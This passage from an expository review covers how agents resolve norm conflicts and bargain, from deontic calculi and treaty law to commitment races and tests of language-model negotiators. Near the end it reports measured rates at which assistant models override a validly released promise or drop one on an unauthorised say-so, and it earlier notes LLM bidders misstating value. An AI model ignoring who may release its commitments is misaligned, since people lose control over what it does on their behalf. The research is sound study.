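A later norm may contradict only part of an earlier one. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) gives the example of a sister who said weeks ago "Do not help me cook" and now says "Help me cook these vegetables." The paper's Defeasible Deontic Inheritance Calculus is a set of logical rules for working out what she wants now. "Deontic" means concerned with obligation, and a conclusion is "defeasible" if further information can overturn it.

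The input is a series of dated statements from one person, each saying that an action is obligatory, optional or forbidden in some situation. The calculus also needs to know which actions are kinds of others, for example that cooking vegetables is a kind of cooking. It then works in two stages:

1. It extends each statement to related actions. A ban on cooking also covers cooking vegetables, because a ban passes down to more specific actions. An obligation passes up to more general ones, so a cyclist who must wear a helmet must wear head protection. Both also apply in narrower situations, such as cycling at night.
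2. It stops an extension where a later statement contradicts it.

The output is the speaker's current view of each action. The sister wants help with the vegetables, but her ban on other help with cooking still applies. If she had asked for help first and then banned it, the ban would have cancelled the whole request.

Olson and colleagues prove that the later-norm rule follows from these principles. They call the more-specific rule a red herring because they find no real conflict in the cases where it gives the same answer regardless of which norm came first. Someone who must cook on Monday but must not cook vegetables that morning, for example, can cook something else. The same was true of the agent that had to place only one sensor.

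In the asparagus example, if the host first told guests to eat asparagus with their fingers and later told them not to eat with their fingers, the calculus would treat the exception as withdrawn, though many guests would assume that it still applied. So would a lawyer who followed the maxim about later general laws. Olson and colleagues note that Horty, who was more concerned with legal theory, ignored the order of norms. Their own aim was to follow one person's changing views, for which order is essential.

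The evidence for the calculus consists of proofs, illustrated with cooking examples. The researchers were still building it into a working system when they published the paper. They considered only one set of norms at a time and left combining the norms of different people or institutions to future work.

### Suspending a norm at a cost

A ranking shows which of two norms takes priority but not by how much. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) gives each norm a weight and lets an agent suspend a norm temporarily, with a penalty for doing so. The agent also needs a model of its surroundings that includes the probability of each outcome of its actions.

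At every step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. If Wₜ is the total weight of the norms it suspends at step t, the cost of a course of action is:

cost = W₀ + γW₁ + γ²W₂ + …

The number γ, which was 0.99 in the tests, makes later violations count for slightly less than earlier ones. Before the agent starts, the program looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost. A policy is a set of instructions for each situation the agent might meet.

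The tests used a simulated robot vacuum cleaner in two rooms with one person. Keeping the rooms clean had a weight of 1, not interrupting a conversation 5, avoiding damage to the robot 200 and preventing injury to the person 40,000. Three of the four scenarios involved conflicts between these norms:

| Situation | Cost of each option | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle that could damage the robot but will dry up in three steps | Wait: 2.97. Vacuum it: 200 | Wait |
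| Broken glass, with no way to warn the person | Vacuum it: 200. Leave it for one step: at least 5,001 | Vacuum |
| Broken glass, with the person on the phone | Interrupt with a warning and leave the glass: 103.96. Vacuum it: 200 | Warn |

In the remaining scenario, the robot had only the cleaning norm. It stopped occasionally to recharge, because a flat battery would have ended its cleaning for good.

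The phone example depends heavily on γ. With γ at 0.99, leaving the room dirty forever adds 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 100, to the total. The interruption adds only 3.96, because there is an 80% chance that the person will still be talking when the robot arrives. If γ were 0.995, the total would be 203.98, and the robot would damage itself by vacuuming the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less.

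The robot received its weights and probabilities in advance, and no other agent used a different set. The method also takes exponentially longer as norms are added.

### Treating norms as arguments

In a master's dissertation posted online in 2025, Joyce represents norms as arguments that attack each other. In one example, a shop assistant must answer the phone immediately but must also serve customers at the till between ten and eleven. The norms attack each other if the phone rings at half past ten.

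The input is a list of norms, the pairs that conflict and a ranking. The program draws each norm as a dot and each conflict as a line between two dots. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It colours the dots so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. The norms of any one colour are therefore compatible.
2. It scores each colour by counting the conflicts in which its norms outrank their opponents. In the tests, it also subtracted the conflicts in which they were outranked.
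3. It keeps the norms of the colour with the highest score.
4. In a fuller version, it also adds any other norm that does not conflict with those it has kept.

The program outputs a set of norms that an agent can follow together, as far as pairwise checks can detect. It would keep all three of R's 24-pallet jobs because no two of them clash.

Joyce proves that the output is always admissible. In argumentation theory, a set of arguments is admissible if its members do not attack each other and the set attacks every argument that attacks one of them. Here, this guarantees only that the norms in the output are compatible, because the program treats every conflict as mutual. Each norm therefore attacks its own attackers, so any compatible set is admissible.

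The method can even drop the most important norm. Suppose a safety rule outranks every other norm but conflicts only with a tidiness rule. If the tidiness rule shares a colour with a norm that outranks two others, that colour may get the higher score. The program would then keep the tidiness rule and drop the safety rule.

Joyce tested the method on random sets of 16 norms with between 1 and 240 conflicts, counting each direction of a conflict separately. When the program simply chose the largest colour, it kept about as many norms as an earlier method that looked for a maximal compatible set, but fewer than the best earlier method. When the norms were ranked, adding the leftover norms increased the number kept but not their importance score. Further versions curtail the remaining norms instead of dropping them, but Joyce did not test these.

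One formula also contradicts its name, *lex posterior* (the later norm prevails), by favouring the norm declared earlier. The tests used an arbitrary ranking, so this did not affect the results. But if only one of two agents used this formula, they could reach opposite conclusions while both claiming to follow the later-norm rule.

### Two rankings at one dock

All these methods need a single ranking, whether it comes from a policy, dominance rules, the dates of one person's statements or a set of weights. At the dock, no one can impose such a ranking on both agents.

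Suppose R made its promise on Monday and F on Tuesday, and only F's load is fresh food. R applies "earlier promise first" and F applies "perishable goods first". If both apply their rules correctly and run Coco on the same facts, each gets a single clear answer, but R's program keeps R's promise and F's program keeps F's.

Rival rules may be worse than no rules, because both agents believe they have settled the conflict. At ten, F's driver expects the bay and R's driver refuses to leave. Without a dominance rule, each program would return two answers, and the agents would know they still had something to settle.

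R and F now have to choose between the two rules. R may argue that its rule should prevail because firms have used it at the dock for longer, and F may argue for its own because it is more specific. The agents now disagree about the rules too, and each again has a reason to go first. A further rule for choosing between these reasons would help only if both agents accepted it. A court can end such a dispute because its decision binds the loser, whichever rule the loser preferred.

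Putting both rules into one program does not solve the problem either, because R's and F's promises would then dominate each other. Coco does not allow such a cycle, since it would imply that R's promise dominates itself. Ajmeri and colleagues leave these cycles to future work.

Weights work no better. R might give its promise a weight of 10 and F might give its own 100, but the numbers have no common unit. If the agents compared them anyway, R could respond by raising its weight to 1,000.

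Even a shared rule may not settle the clash if the agents disagree about the facts. Under "earlier promise first", F might date its promise from a supply contract signed last year instead of Tuesday's order, and R may have no right to see that contract. Under "perishable goods first", R might add a crate of yoghurt to its load and claim the same priority as F.

### Agreeing on the ranking beforehand

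R and F could agree on a ranking before they need it. This would not require a governor, because the agreement would be one of the higher-order commitments that Singh describes.

Whether F and R would agree on a rule depends on what each expects to lose. Suppose they clash ten times a year, and each time the loser delivers ten pallets late. If F always carries fresh food and R never does, "perishable goods first" means that R delivers 100 pallets late a year and F none. R has no reason to accept that rule unless it gets something in return. If each is equally likely to have made the earlier promise, "earlier promise first" would make each deliver about 50 pallets late, but F would still prefer "perishable goods first".

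If both firms carried mixed goods and were equally likely to have the perishable load when they clashed, each could expect about 50 late pallets under either rule. "Perishable goods first" would also save food from spoiling, so both would have a reason to choose it. Agents are therefore most likely to agree on a rule when they cannot predict which of them it will favour. They are least likely to agree when they first meet in the middle of a clash, because they can already tell who would win under each rule, as R and F can at nine o'clock on the morning of the delivery.

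Agents also have more reason to agree on a rule if a mismatch would harm them more than losing. After the collision at Überlingen, having all crews follow the same rule mattered far more than which crew had to descend. No airline could expect the rule to favour it every time. A standoff over ten pallets gives R and F much less reason to agree, though frequent standoffs might still persuade them.

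An agreement needs definitions of terms such as "perishable" and "earlier", a way to check the facts, and a rule for ties. It also has to stay fixed while the agents rely on it, which is harder if they can rewrite the ranking themselves. Most importantly, it binds only those who accepted it. A third firm that arrives at ten can ignore the ranking, and R's customer can still demand 40 pallets by noon.

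### Incompatible treaties

States have long faced this problem, because they make treaties with different partners and have no common legislature above them. Under Article 30 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if the same states are parties to two successive treaties on the same subject, the later treaty prevails wherever the two are incompatible. This is reasonable because all the states that made the first treaty have agreed to the second.

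The later-norm rule does not settle a clash between promises made to different partners. Suppose state A promises state B exclusive use of a harbour, and then promises the same thing to state C. A is bound by both treaties, the first in its relations with B and the second in its relations with C. Article 30 gives neither treaty priority, and A is answerable to whichever partner it lets down.

A dispute in Central America followed the same pattern long before the Vienna Convention. In 1914 Nicaragua signed the Bryan–Chamorro Treaty, which gave the United States rights to build a canal across the country. Costa Rica objected that an 1858 treaty entitled it to be consulted first. In 1916 the Central American Court of Justice found that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's rights, but it declined to declare the new treaty void because the United States had not accepted its jurisdiction. Nicaragua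 rejected the ruling.

R would be in a similar position if it promised its customer 40 pallets by noon and then promised F that it would leave the bay at ten. Neither promise would excuse R for breaking the other.

Article 103 of the United Nations Charter is the main exception. It makes members' Charter obligations prevail over their obligations under any other international agreement, and Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is expressly subject to it. In 1992 Libya relied on an aviation treaty, the Montreal Convention, to resist demands that it hand over two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing, and asked the International Court of Justice for interim protection. The court refused because the Security Council had since ordered Libya to comply and, under Article 103, that obligation appeared to prevail over the Montreal Convention.

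This ranking works largely because almost every state has joined the United Nations. When two members sign a treaty, both have already accepted that the Charter comes first. The Security Council also gives the ranking some support, and it has part of a governor's power because its decisions can bind members without their individual consent.

R and F could copy the first feature without the second. Every firm that uses the dock could sign the same priority rules, and each could write into its customer contracts that deliveries are subject to them. Article 30 provides a similar rule for states. If a treaty contains a clause making it subject to another treaty, the other treaty prevails. R's customer would then have accepted from the start that 10 of its 40 pallets might arrive late when the dock's rules put F first.

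## Settling a clash by bargaining, and what happens when both sides are already bound

R and F signed no priority rules in advance, so at nine o'clock neither can cite a ranking that the other has accepted. They can still agree that one will pay the other to wait, which requires them to settle on a price but not on whose promise matters more.

Suppose each agent's contract with its customer sets a flat penalty for lateness, $40 for R and $150 for F. If the agents fail to agree, their drivers block each other at ten and both deliveries are late. If R gives way, it still pays its own $40, but F delivers on time and saves $150. F can therefore offer R x dollars to wait. Compared with a breakdown, R gains x and F gains 150 − x, so both do better at any price between $0 and $150. R could instead pay F to wait, but that would save only R's $40, leaving much less to share.

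### Conceding in small steps

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, studied negotiation between machines that different people have designed. They are known for a procedure called the monotonic concession protocol. The two researchers coined the name in 1994, according to Endriss (2006), in *Bilateral Negotiation*, a lecture on the subject, although the ideas behind it are older. The protocol works as follows:

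1. Both agents propose a deal at the same time.
2. If one agent's proposal is at least as good for the other as the other's own proposal, they have a deal.
3. Otherwise, each agent either repeats its proposal or makes one that is better for the other side. It cannot take back a concession, which is why the protocol is called monotonic.
4. If neither agent concedes in a round, the negotiation breaks down.

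The protocol leaves open which agent should concede. A rule named after the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen fills the gap. Each agent works out a risk value for itself and for the other:

risk = (gain from own proposal − gain from the other's proposal) / gain from own proposal

The numerator is what the agent would lose by giving in, and the denominator is what it would lose if negotiation broke down. An agent with a value of 0.9 would lose almost as much by giving in as by a breakdown, so it has little reason to concede. The agent with the lower value concedes just enough that the other agent's value becomes the lower one.

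At the dock, R opens by asking for $120 and F by offering $20. R would gain 120 from its own proposal and 20 from F's, so its risk value is 100/120, or 0.83. F would gain 130 from its own proposal and 30 from R's, so its value is 100/130, or 0.77. F concedes. If the agents deal in whole dollars, the negotiation begins like this:

| R asks | F offers | R's risk | F's risk | Who concedes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
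| $120 | $20 | 0.833 | 0.769 | F |
| $120 | $31 | 0.742 | 0.748 | R |
| $118 | $31 | 0.737 | 0.731 | F |
| $118 | $33 | 0.720 | 0.726 | R |

With these penalties, R has to concede whenever its price and F's offer add up to more than $150, and F has to concede whenever they add up to less, so the two figures converge on $75. At that price R is $35 ahead after paying its own penalty, and F has halved its loss, though ten pallets still reach R's customer late. The same price maximises the product of the two gains, x(150 − x), which is the solution John Nash proposed for bargaining problems in 1950.

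The opening offers make little difference. If R had opened at $140, it would have had to concede first, and the price would still have ended near $75.

Each agent's beliefs about the other's losses matter much more. To calculate F's risk value, R must know F's penalty. If F convinced R that the penalty was only $100, the rule would lead to a price of $50, and F would save $25 by lying. R could gain from a different lie. If it convinced F that R's driver would win any standoff and deliver on time, F would believe that R lost $40 by waiting, and the price would rise to $95.

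The rule can also fail on the last step. If R asks for $76 and F offers $74, their risk values are equal and either could close the gap by conceding, but each would prefer the other to do it. If both hold out for one more round, the protocol ends the negotiation and both deliveries are late over a $2 difference. The agents could avoid this by agreeing to toss a coin when their risk values are equal.

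Carrying out the deal raises a similar problem. If F pays at nine, R may still stay in the bay at ten, and if R leaves first, F may not pay. Yolum and Singh (2007) adapted monotonic concession to commitments for this reason. They point out that an agent that commits incautiously takes a risk, while agents that are too cautious can deadlock because none will move first.

### How language-model agents handle incompatible demands

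An agent built on a language model may not follow Zeuthen's rule, or any rule, when it bargains. In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two such agents divide the width of a road, one representing self-driving vehicles and the other human drivers. These agents had only the road's width to divide, whereas the agents on the power grid could trade diesel against battery power.

In each round, an agent chose a private target, then announced a public claim with a message. The agents had a deal as soon as their claims added up to no more than the whole road. Each round of delay reduced the value of a deal by 10%. If the agents had not agreed after five rounds, a program divided the road in proportion to the traffic.

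The researchers varied the amount of each kind of traffic, the agents' instructions and whether the agents received background information about traffic and safety. They ran 1,080 trials, all with Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. With the background information, the agents reached these results:

| Instructions | Trials that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Both agents claim as much road as possible | 31.85% |
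| Only the human drivers' agent seeks a fair division | 54.81% |
| Only the self-driving vehicles' agent seeks a fair division | 83.70% |
| Both agents seek a fair division | 99.26% |

Agents that both wanted as much as possible agreed least often when the two kinds of traffic were equal. They agreed in 1 of 15 such trials, compared with 42 of 120 when the traffic was unequal. An imbalance may have given them an obvious reason for one side to get more, but 15 trials are too few to be sure.

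Two fair-minded agents agreed easily, but both made modest claims, and in more than a quarter of trials they left a substantial part of the road unclaimed. When two aggressive agents did agree, they almost always divided nearly all of the road.

More information sometimes made agreement less likely. When only the human drivers' agent sought a fair division, the agents agreed in 70.37% of trials without the background information and 54.81% with it. From the negotiation records, it appears that the agent used human reaction times and safety margins to justify larger claims. An agent at the dock that knew a great deal about spoilage might do the same.

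Zhou and colleagues tested a single model and ran each situation only three times. Their agents also lost less by failing to agree than R and F would, because the program still gave each side a share. But firms usually instruct their agents to get a good price, so the aggressive agents are probably the closer match for the dock, and about two-thirds of their negotiations failed.

A fixed format for offers may help a little. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, compared free conversation with a structured exchange of offers, using two models and 30 negotiations in each condition. The structure raised the agreement rate from about 97% for one model and 93.3% for the other to 100% for both, a difference of one or two negotiations. In an auction where honest bidding was the best strategy, one model always bid its true value. The other did so in only 3.3% of trials,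 though its bids were close. So R could not assume that F's agent would state its penalty honestly, even under rules that rewarded honesty.

Opening offers hardly matter under Zeuthen's rule, but they seem to matter a great deal when language models bargain. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) found that agents could work out what the other side valued but did not reliably use this to get a better deal. Their final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers instead of on what each side valued. An agent that opened at $140 might therefore do better against a language model than against a program that followed Zeuthen's rule.

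### Gaining an advantage by binding oneself

An agent can also get a better price by making itself unable to accept a worse one. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000. He makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then leave him worse off than not buying. If the seller learns of the bet, she can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

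R could do this by signing a contract to pay an outsider $200 if it waits for less than $120. F would then have to choose between paying $120 and losing $150. The contract works because it makes conceding expensive for R. But F's promise to its own customer weakens F's position, because the $150 penalty makes a breakdown expensive for F.

Schelling points out a flaw in such bets. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, leaving the third party with nothing. The buyer is safer if the third party is hard to reach. The buyer can get a similar result by sending an agent with fixed instructions. If the retailer programmed R never to accept less than $120 and could not be contacted until noon, F would gain nothing by arguing with R.

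F's principal can use the same tactic. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter in a society where everyone regards a certain oath as absolutely binding. The oath takes effect on signing, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If both sign before either letter arrives, they are committed to incompatible prices and there is no sale. The same could happen at the dock if R had a minimum of $120 and the food company had programmed F with a limit of $20.

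### Why both sides may try it anyway

Sensible agents may still risk deadlock. Suppose two agents have 100 to share and each can try to commit to a demand of 80. Each attempt succeeds half the time. If both succeed, they deadlock and get nothing. If only one succeeds, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If neither does, they get 50 each.

When both attempt it, the four combinations of success and failure are equally likely, so an agent's average result is (0 + 80 + 20 + 50) / 4, or 37.5. If only one agent attempts it, that agent gets 80 or 50 with equal probability, an average of 65, while the other gets 20 or 50, an average of 35.

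| | The other agent attempts | The other agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt to commit | 37.5 | 65 |
| Do not attempt | 35 | 50 |

Each agent does better by attempting, whatever the other does. So both attempt, a quarter of cases end in deadlock, and each agent averages 37.5 instead of the 50 it could have had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends on the probability q that an attempt succeeds. An agent facing a rival's attempt averages 50 − 50q² if it makes its own attempt and 50 − 30q if it does not, so attempting is better only when q is below 0.6. Above 0.6, a collision is likely enough that the best response to a rival's attempt is to hold back. The agents would then have to determine which of them held back.

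Vincent Crawford made a related point in 1982 in a formal model of Schelling's argument. As Dutta (2011) describes it in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, each agent makes a demand before it knows how large the penalty for backing down would be. If the demands are incompatible, each learns its own penalty and decides whether to back down. When a high penalty is likely, the agents can usually settle on compatible demands. When one is unlikely, they risk making excessive demands, some of which end in deadlock. In Dutta's version, some risk of deadlock is unavoidable if the probability of a high penalty is less than one half.

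Ellingsen and Miettinen reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2008. In their model, agents choose how much to demand, and each attempt to commit succeeds with a fixed probability q. Both agents demand as much as possible, so an agent that didn't try to commit would get nothing whenever its rival succeeded. Each agent therefore does better by trying to commit whenever success is less than certain, and the two deadlock with probability q².

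Dutta objects that this model forces an agent to back down at random, regardless of what the other agent does, even though an agent that sees its rival backing down has a strong reason to stand firm. He analyses a model in which the cost of backing down can take any value in a range and both agents learn it almost exactly before they decide. A larger demand has a further disadvantage in his model, because it leaves less for the other side and makes that side more likely to hold out. If both agents face the same cost, no equilibrium of his model ends in deadlock.

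People may also be more restrained than these models assume. In an experiment reported in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of people divided €12. One person proposed a division, and the offer failed if it fell below the responder's minimum. In one version, the responder could commit to that minimum in advance and reveal it. Since the proposer would get only €2 without a deal, a purely selfish responder should have demanded €10. Most demanded about half. When both could commit at the same time, both again chose about half, and in the later rounds almost every pair reached a deal.

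The participants could all see that half of €12 was €6, but R and F have no such obvious figure. Dividing the gains equally gives $75 if R's penalty is unavoidable, but R could argue for $95 by treating its $40 as a cost of waiting. The experiment's commitments also never failed, which should make people more careful, as in the example above when q is high.

### Commitment races

If the first visible commitment wins, each side wants to make its own as early as possible. The retailer might set R's minimum on the morning of the delivery. The food company could anticipate this and set F's maximum the night before, so the retailer would do better to act a week earlier. The earlier they commit, the less they know about the deliveries, the penalties and each other.

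*The Commitment Races problem*, an online essay by Kokotajlo (2019), argues that consequentialists can get caught in such races and that commitments made too soon can have disastrous results. Kokotajlo was particularly concerned with artificial general intelligence that can modify itself. He uses "consequentialist" to mean an agent that does not care about historical facts, such as whether its present options result from someone else's malicious behaviour. Committing early against such an agent is profitable. If R has bound itself to $120, a consequentialist F pays, because $120 is less than $150 and F does not care how R's demand came about.

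F could adopt a policy of refusing any demand that R had bound itself to in order to exploit F. If R knew this, it would have no reason to bind itself. But the policy is also a commitment, and it helps only if R learns of it before binding itself. R might also disagree with F about what counts as exploitation. If R regarded $120 as fair pay for disrupting its morning, the two would again be in deadlock.

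Kokotajlo introduced his essay as "Strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held," though he later added that it had stood the test of time. The problem still had no agreed solution in 2025. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argued that an agent could resist such pressure by not simulating the other agent until after making its own commitment. In April 2025 the essay's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the method might keep a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

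### Conditional commitments

An agent can make its commitment depend on the other agent's instead of binding itself to a fixed demand. Kalai and colleagues analysed commitments of this sort in 2010. In the example with 100 to share, each agent could promise: "I will not try to commit to 80 if you have made this same promise, but otherwise I will." If both make the promise, each gets 50. An agent that refuses and tries for 80 meets a rival doing the same and averages only 37.5, so neither has a reason to refuse.

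This requires each promise to be binding, visible to the other side and fixed before anyone acts. The agents must also word their conditions carefully. If R promised to leave the bay once F had paid and F promised to pay once R had left, both could keep their promises by doing nothing.

Even when the mechanism works, the agents must still choose among many possible deals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain that, in general, such commitments can support any achievable result that gives each agent at least what it could guarantee for itself. In the example, an agent can guarantee an average of 37.5 by attempting to commit. Conditional promises could therefore support an even division, but also an average of 62.5 for R and 37.5 for F, or the reverse. Each agent would want to make a promise that required the uneven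 division that favours it, so the conditions would not match and the original conflict would remain unresolved.

### Programs that read each other

Software can make conditional commitments directly visible, because one program can read another's code. In a setup Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004, each side submits a program that receives the other's source code and then chooses an action. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither side could do better by replacing its own.

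*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes Tennenholtz's simplest example, a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In the example with 100 to share, cooperating means not trying to commit. Two copies of the program would get 50 each, while anyone who submitted a different program would face an attempt to commit and average at most 37.5.

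An exact comparison is fragile, because two programs that behave the same way may differ by a blank space. Later researchers therefore designed programs that search for a proof of how the other program will behave. One such program cooperates if it finds a proof, within a set length, that the other will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of this program both find the proof and cooperate if the permitted length is great enough, even though the process seems circular, since each has to prove that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself.

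All this assumes that each program can read the other's complete code and that this is the code that will run. In practice, an agent may only be able to question the other as a black box, or may know only that both belong to the same family of models. Duclaux and colleagues, who call full transparency a strong assumption, extended the theory to programs with partial information about each other. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation.

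Commercial rivals have another reason to keep their code private. If F's program contained its $150 penalty, R could read the figure and ask for $149. Reading a language model's code would also help R little, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights.

The firms could have their language models write small, readable programs to negotiate for them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tested models on this kind of task. The best answered more than 85% of questions correctly when tested on reasoning about such programs. In a simulated population of agents with cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximising aims, the programs they wrote came close to program equilibria. But an equilibrium can still be bad, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma.

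### Making every outcome less costly

In a safe Pareto improvement, which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022, the agents leave their dispute as it is but agree in advance to make its possible outcomes better for both. They therefore don't have to agree on which deal to choose or who would have won.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Each driver may expect the other to swerve, so neither will accept a coin toss. The researchers construct a symbolic version of the game, in which the players write down moves that have no effect in themselves. A binding agreement then translates each pair of moves into real actions and payments. The first number in each pair below is the first driver's payoff:

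| Moves | Original game | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the game keeps the same structure and each driver should play it the same way. But no outcome is worse for either driver, and most are better, whatever they believed about each other.

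The improvement is possible because the second driver in this version can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. Without payments, the second driver would never concede, since swerving always gives that driver more. With binding payments, however, the drivers can share the 8. If only the first dares in the symbolic game, the second concedes in the real game and receives 3 from the first, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both dare in the symbolic game, then in the real game they both dare with a probability of 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2 each.

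The agents with 100 to share have no such unused option. They already divide the whole amount whenever either gives way, so the only outcome they can improve is deadlock. But an agreement that did this would give each agent less reason to give way, and might produce more deadlocks.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outside investor can solve this problem in almost any game where the total to be shared can vary. Suppose the agents replace their attempts to commit with symbolic ones that have the same chance of success. If both succeed, they actually share the 100 but then hand all of it to the investor. This happens a quarter of the time, so the investor expects to receive 25 and might pay the agents 24 in advance for the right to it. Each agent starts with an extra 12 and otherwise faces the same choices, so its average rises from 37.5 to 49.5.

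The investor would have to estimate how often both agents would succeed. The investor would also have to trust them, because once they had the 24, they could secretly agree not to make any attempts, take 50 each and leave the investor with nothing. R and F would also need time to find an investor and a way to enforce the contract.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to programs that read each other. In its method, called renegotiation, each program works out what would happen by default and has a function that replaces a bad outcome with one that is at least as good for both. At the dock, R's and F's programs could replace a blocked bay with a deal in which R waits. They would still need compatible functions. If R's function replaced the deadlock with a payment of $120 and F's replaced it with a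 payment of $20, they would still disagree about the renegotiated outcome.

All these schemes also assume that an agent will treat a symbolic or redirected loss as seriously as a real one. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this. In their example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves the market. Bob gives his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to attract threats. The agent must care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If Bob's agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

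The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat, and compared four ways of making a model respond to both in the same way. Explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked much less well than fine-tuning the model, which they did with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, or dividing the task into three steps. The model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, then translates any such message into the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally responds to the translation without any mention of surrogate goals. This three-step method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

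Bob benefits only if Alice believes his agent cares about burned money. If she doubts it, she will threaten the advertisements as before. Likewise, R would need evidence of how F's agent worked before replacing a threat to block the bay with a harmless one.

### When both limits are already fixed

Conditional commitments, readable programs and safe Pareto improvements all have to be in place before the agents bind themselves. If the retailer has already set R's minimum at $120 and the food company has set F's maximum at $20, the agents can exchange messages until ten without reaching a deal.

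Some commitments weaken with time. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments lapse at random, and agents that have made incompatible demands wait until one of them is free to accept the other's terms. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the agreement becomes. But a limit in a program does not lapse by itself, and R and F have only an hour. Unless someone at the retailer or the food company changes one of the limits before ten, both drivers will claim the bay, and F will lose $150 that it could have saved by paying R $75.

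## Releasing, breaking and paying for a commitment

If R accepts F's $75 and waits, R's customer gets ten pallets late. Suppose the delay costs that customer $60. R pays the $40 penalty in its contract, so R ends up $35 better off and its customer $20 worse off, though the customer had no say in the deal. F's customer would have lost $200 if F had been late, so the delay falls on the customer who loses less from it. But that is partly luck, because R and F compared only their penalties, and neither penalty covers its customer's full loss.

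R could instead have asked its customer for a release. If R paid $65 for it, the customer would be $5 better off and R would keep $10 of F's money. R keeps more by breaking its promise and paying the $40, although the customer may then take its business elsewhere.

### Who can release a promise

R's customer can release R from its promise, but the retailer cannot, even though it gives R orders. If the retailer tells R to leave the bay at ten, R has to leave, but doing so breaks its promise and the customer can claim the penalty. F cannot release R either, even if it sends R the last message before ten.

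Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether language models respect these limits. They define the set of people with standing over a commitment c as:

St(c) = {y} ∪ {z : y named z to decide on c} ∪ {z : π lets z release c}

Here y is the creditor and π is the policy of the agent's operator. Each commitment has its own set, so the same colleague can have standing over one promise but not another.

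A person's rank does not determine whether they can release an assistant from a promise. Suppose an assistant has promised Alice that it will book a meeting room, and Alice has asked Bob, a colleague of equal rank, to decide about the booking while she is away. Bob can cancel it, but Alice's manager, who outranks them both, cannot unless a policy allows it. Earlier work on assistants that serve several people mostly ranked the speakers, or their instructions, by authority, which would wrongly let the manager cancel. Obeying whoever spoke last also fails, because that could be anyone in the chat.

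| Who cancels | Going by standing | Going by rank | Going by the last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| Bob, whom Alice named | Drop | Keep | Drop |
| Another colleague | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Alice's manager | Keep | Drop | Drop |

Some messages don't release the assistant from a promise but still affect what it should do. If a colleague reports that Alice no longer wants the room, the assistant should treat the report as evidence of what Alice said and ask her. If anyone says the room is closed on Friday, the assistant should check before giving up. If Alice cancels and a colleague then says to go ahead, the promise remains cancelled, because the colleague has no more authority to revive it than to release it.

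### How language models respond to a cancellation

Each of Wei and colleagues' 1,440 episodes is a scripted conversation in a company chat. A team member asks the assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room once an agenda is final. The transcript already includes the assistant's promise, which is worded the same way no matter who later cancels. After some unrelated messages, somebody cancels. Then, after either one or twenty more steps, an automatic message announces that the condition holds, and the assistant has to act or refrain.

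The researchers varied who cancelled and how, which gave 15 situations. They ran each one with and without a cancellation policy, with short and long delays, with eight kinds of promise, and with three sets of names and wording. They used two of the eight kinds of promise to tune their prompts, so the results come from the 1,080 episodes that used the other six.

An assistant makes an unauthorised release when it drops a promise on the word of someone without standing to release it and does not ask the creditor. It makes an override when it carries out a promise after someone with standing has released it. A test has to measure both mistakes, because an assistant could avoid every unauthorised release by never dropping a promise, and every override by dropping them all. Each pair of figures in the table below gives the rate without the policy, then the rate with it.

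| Model | Override | Unauthorised release | Dropped with no cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67%, 62% | 18%, 13% | 8%, 6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53%, 43% | 19%, 5% | 8%, 6% |
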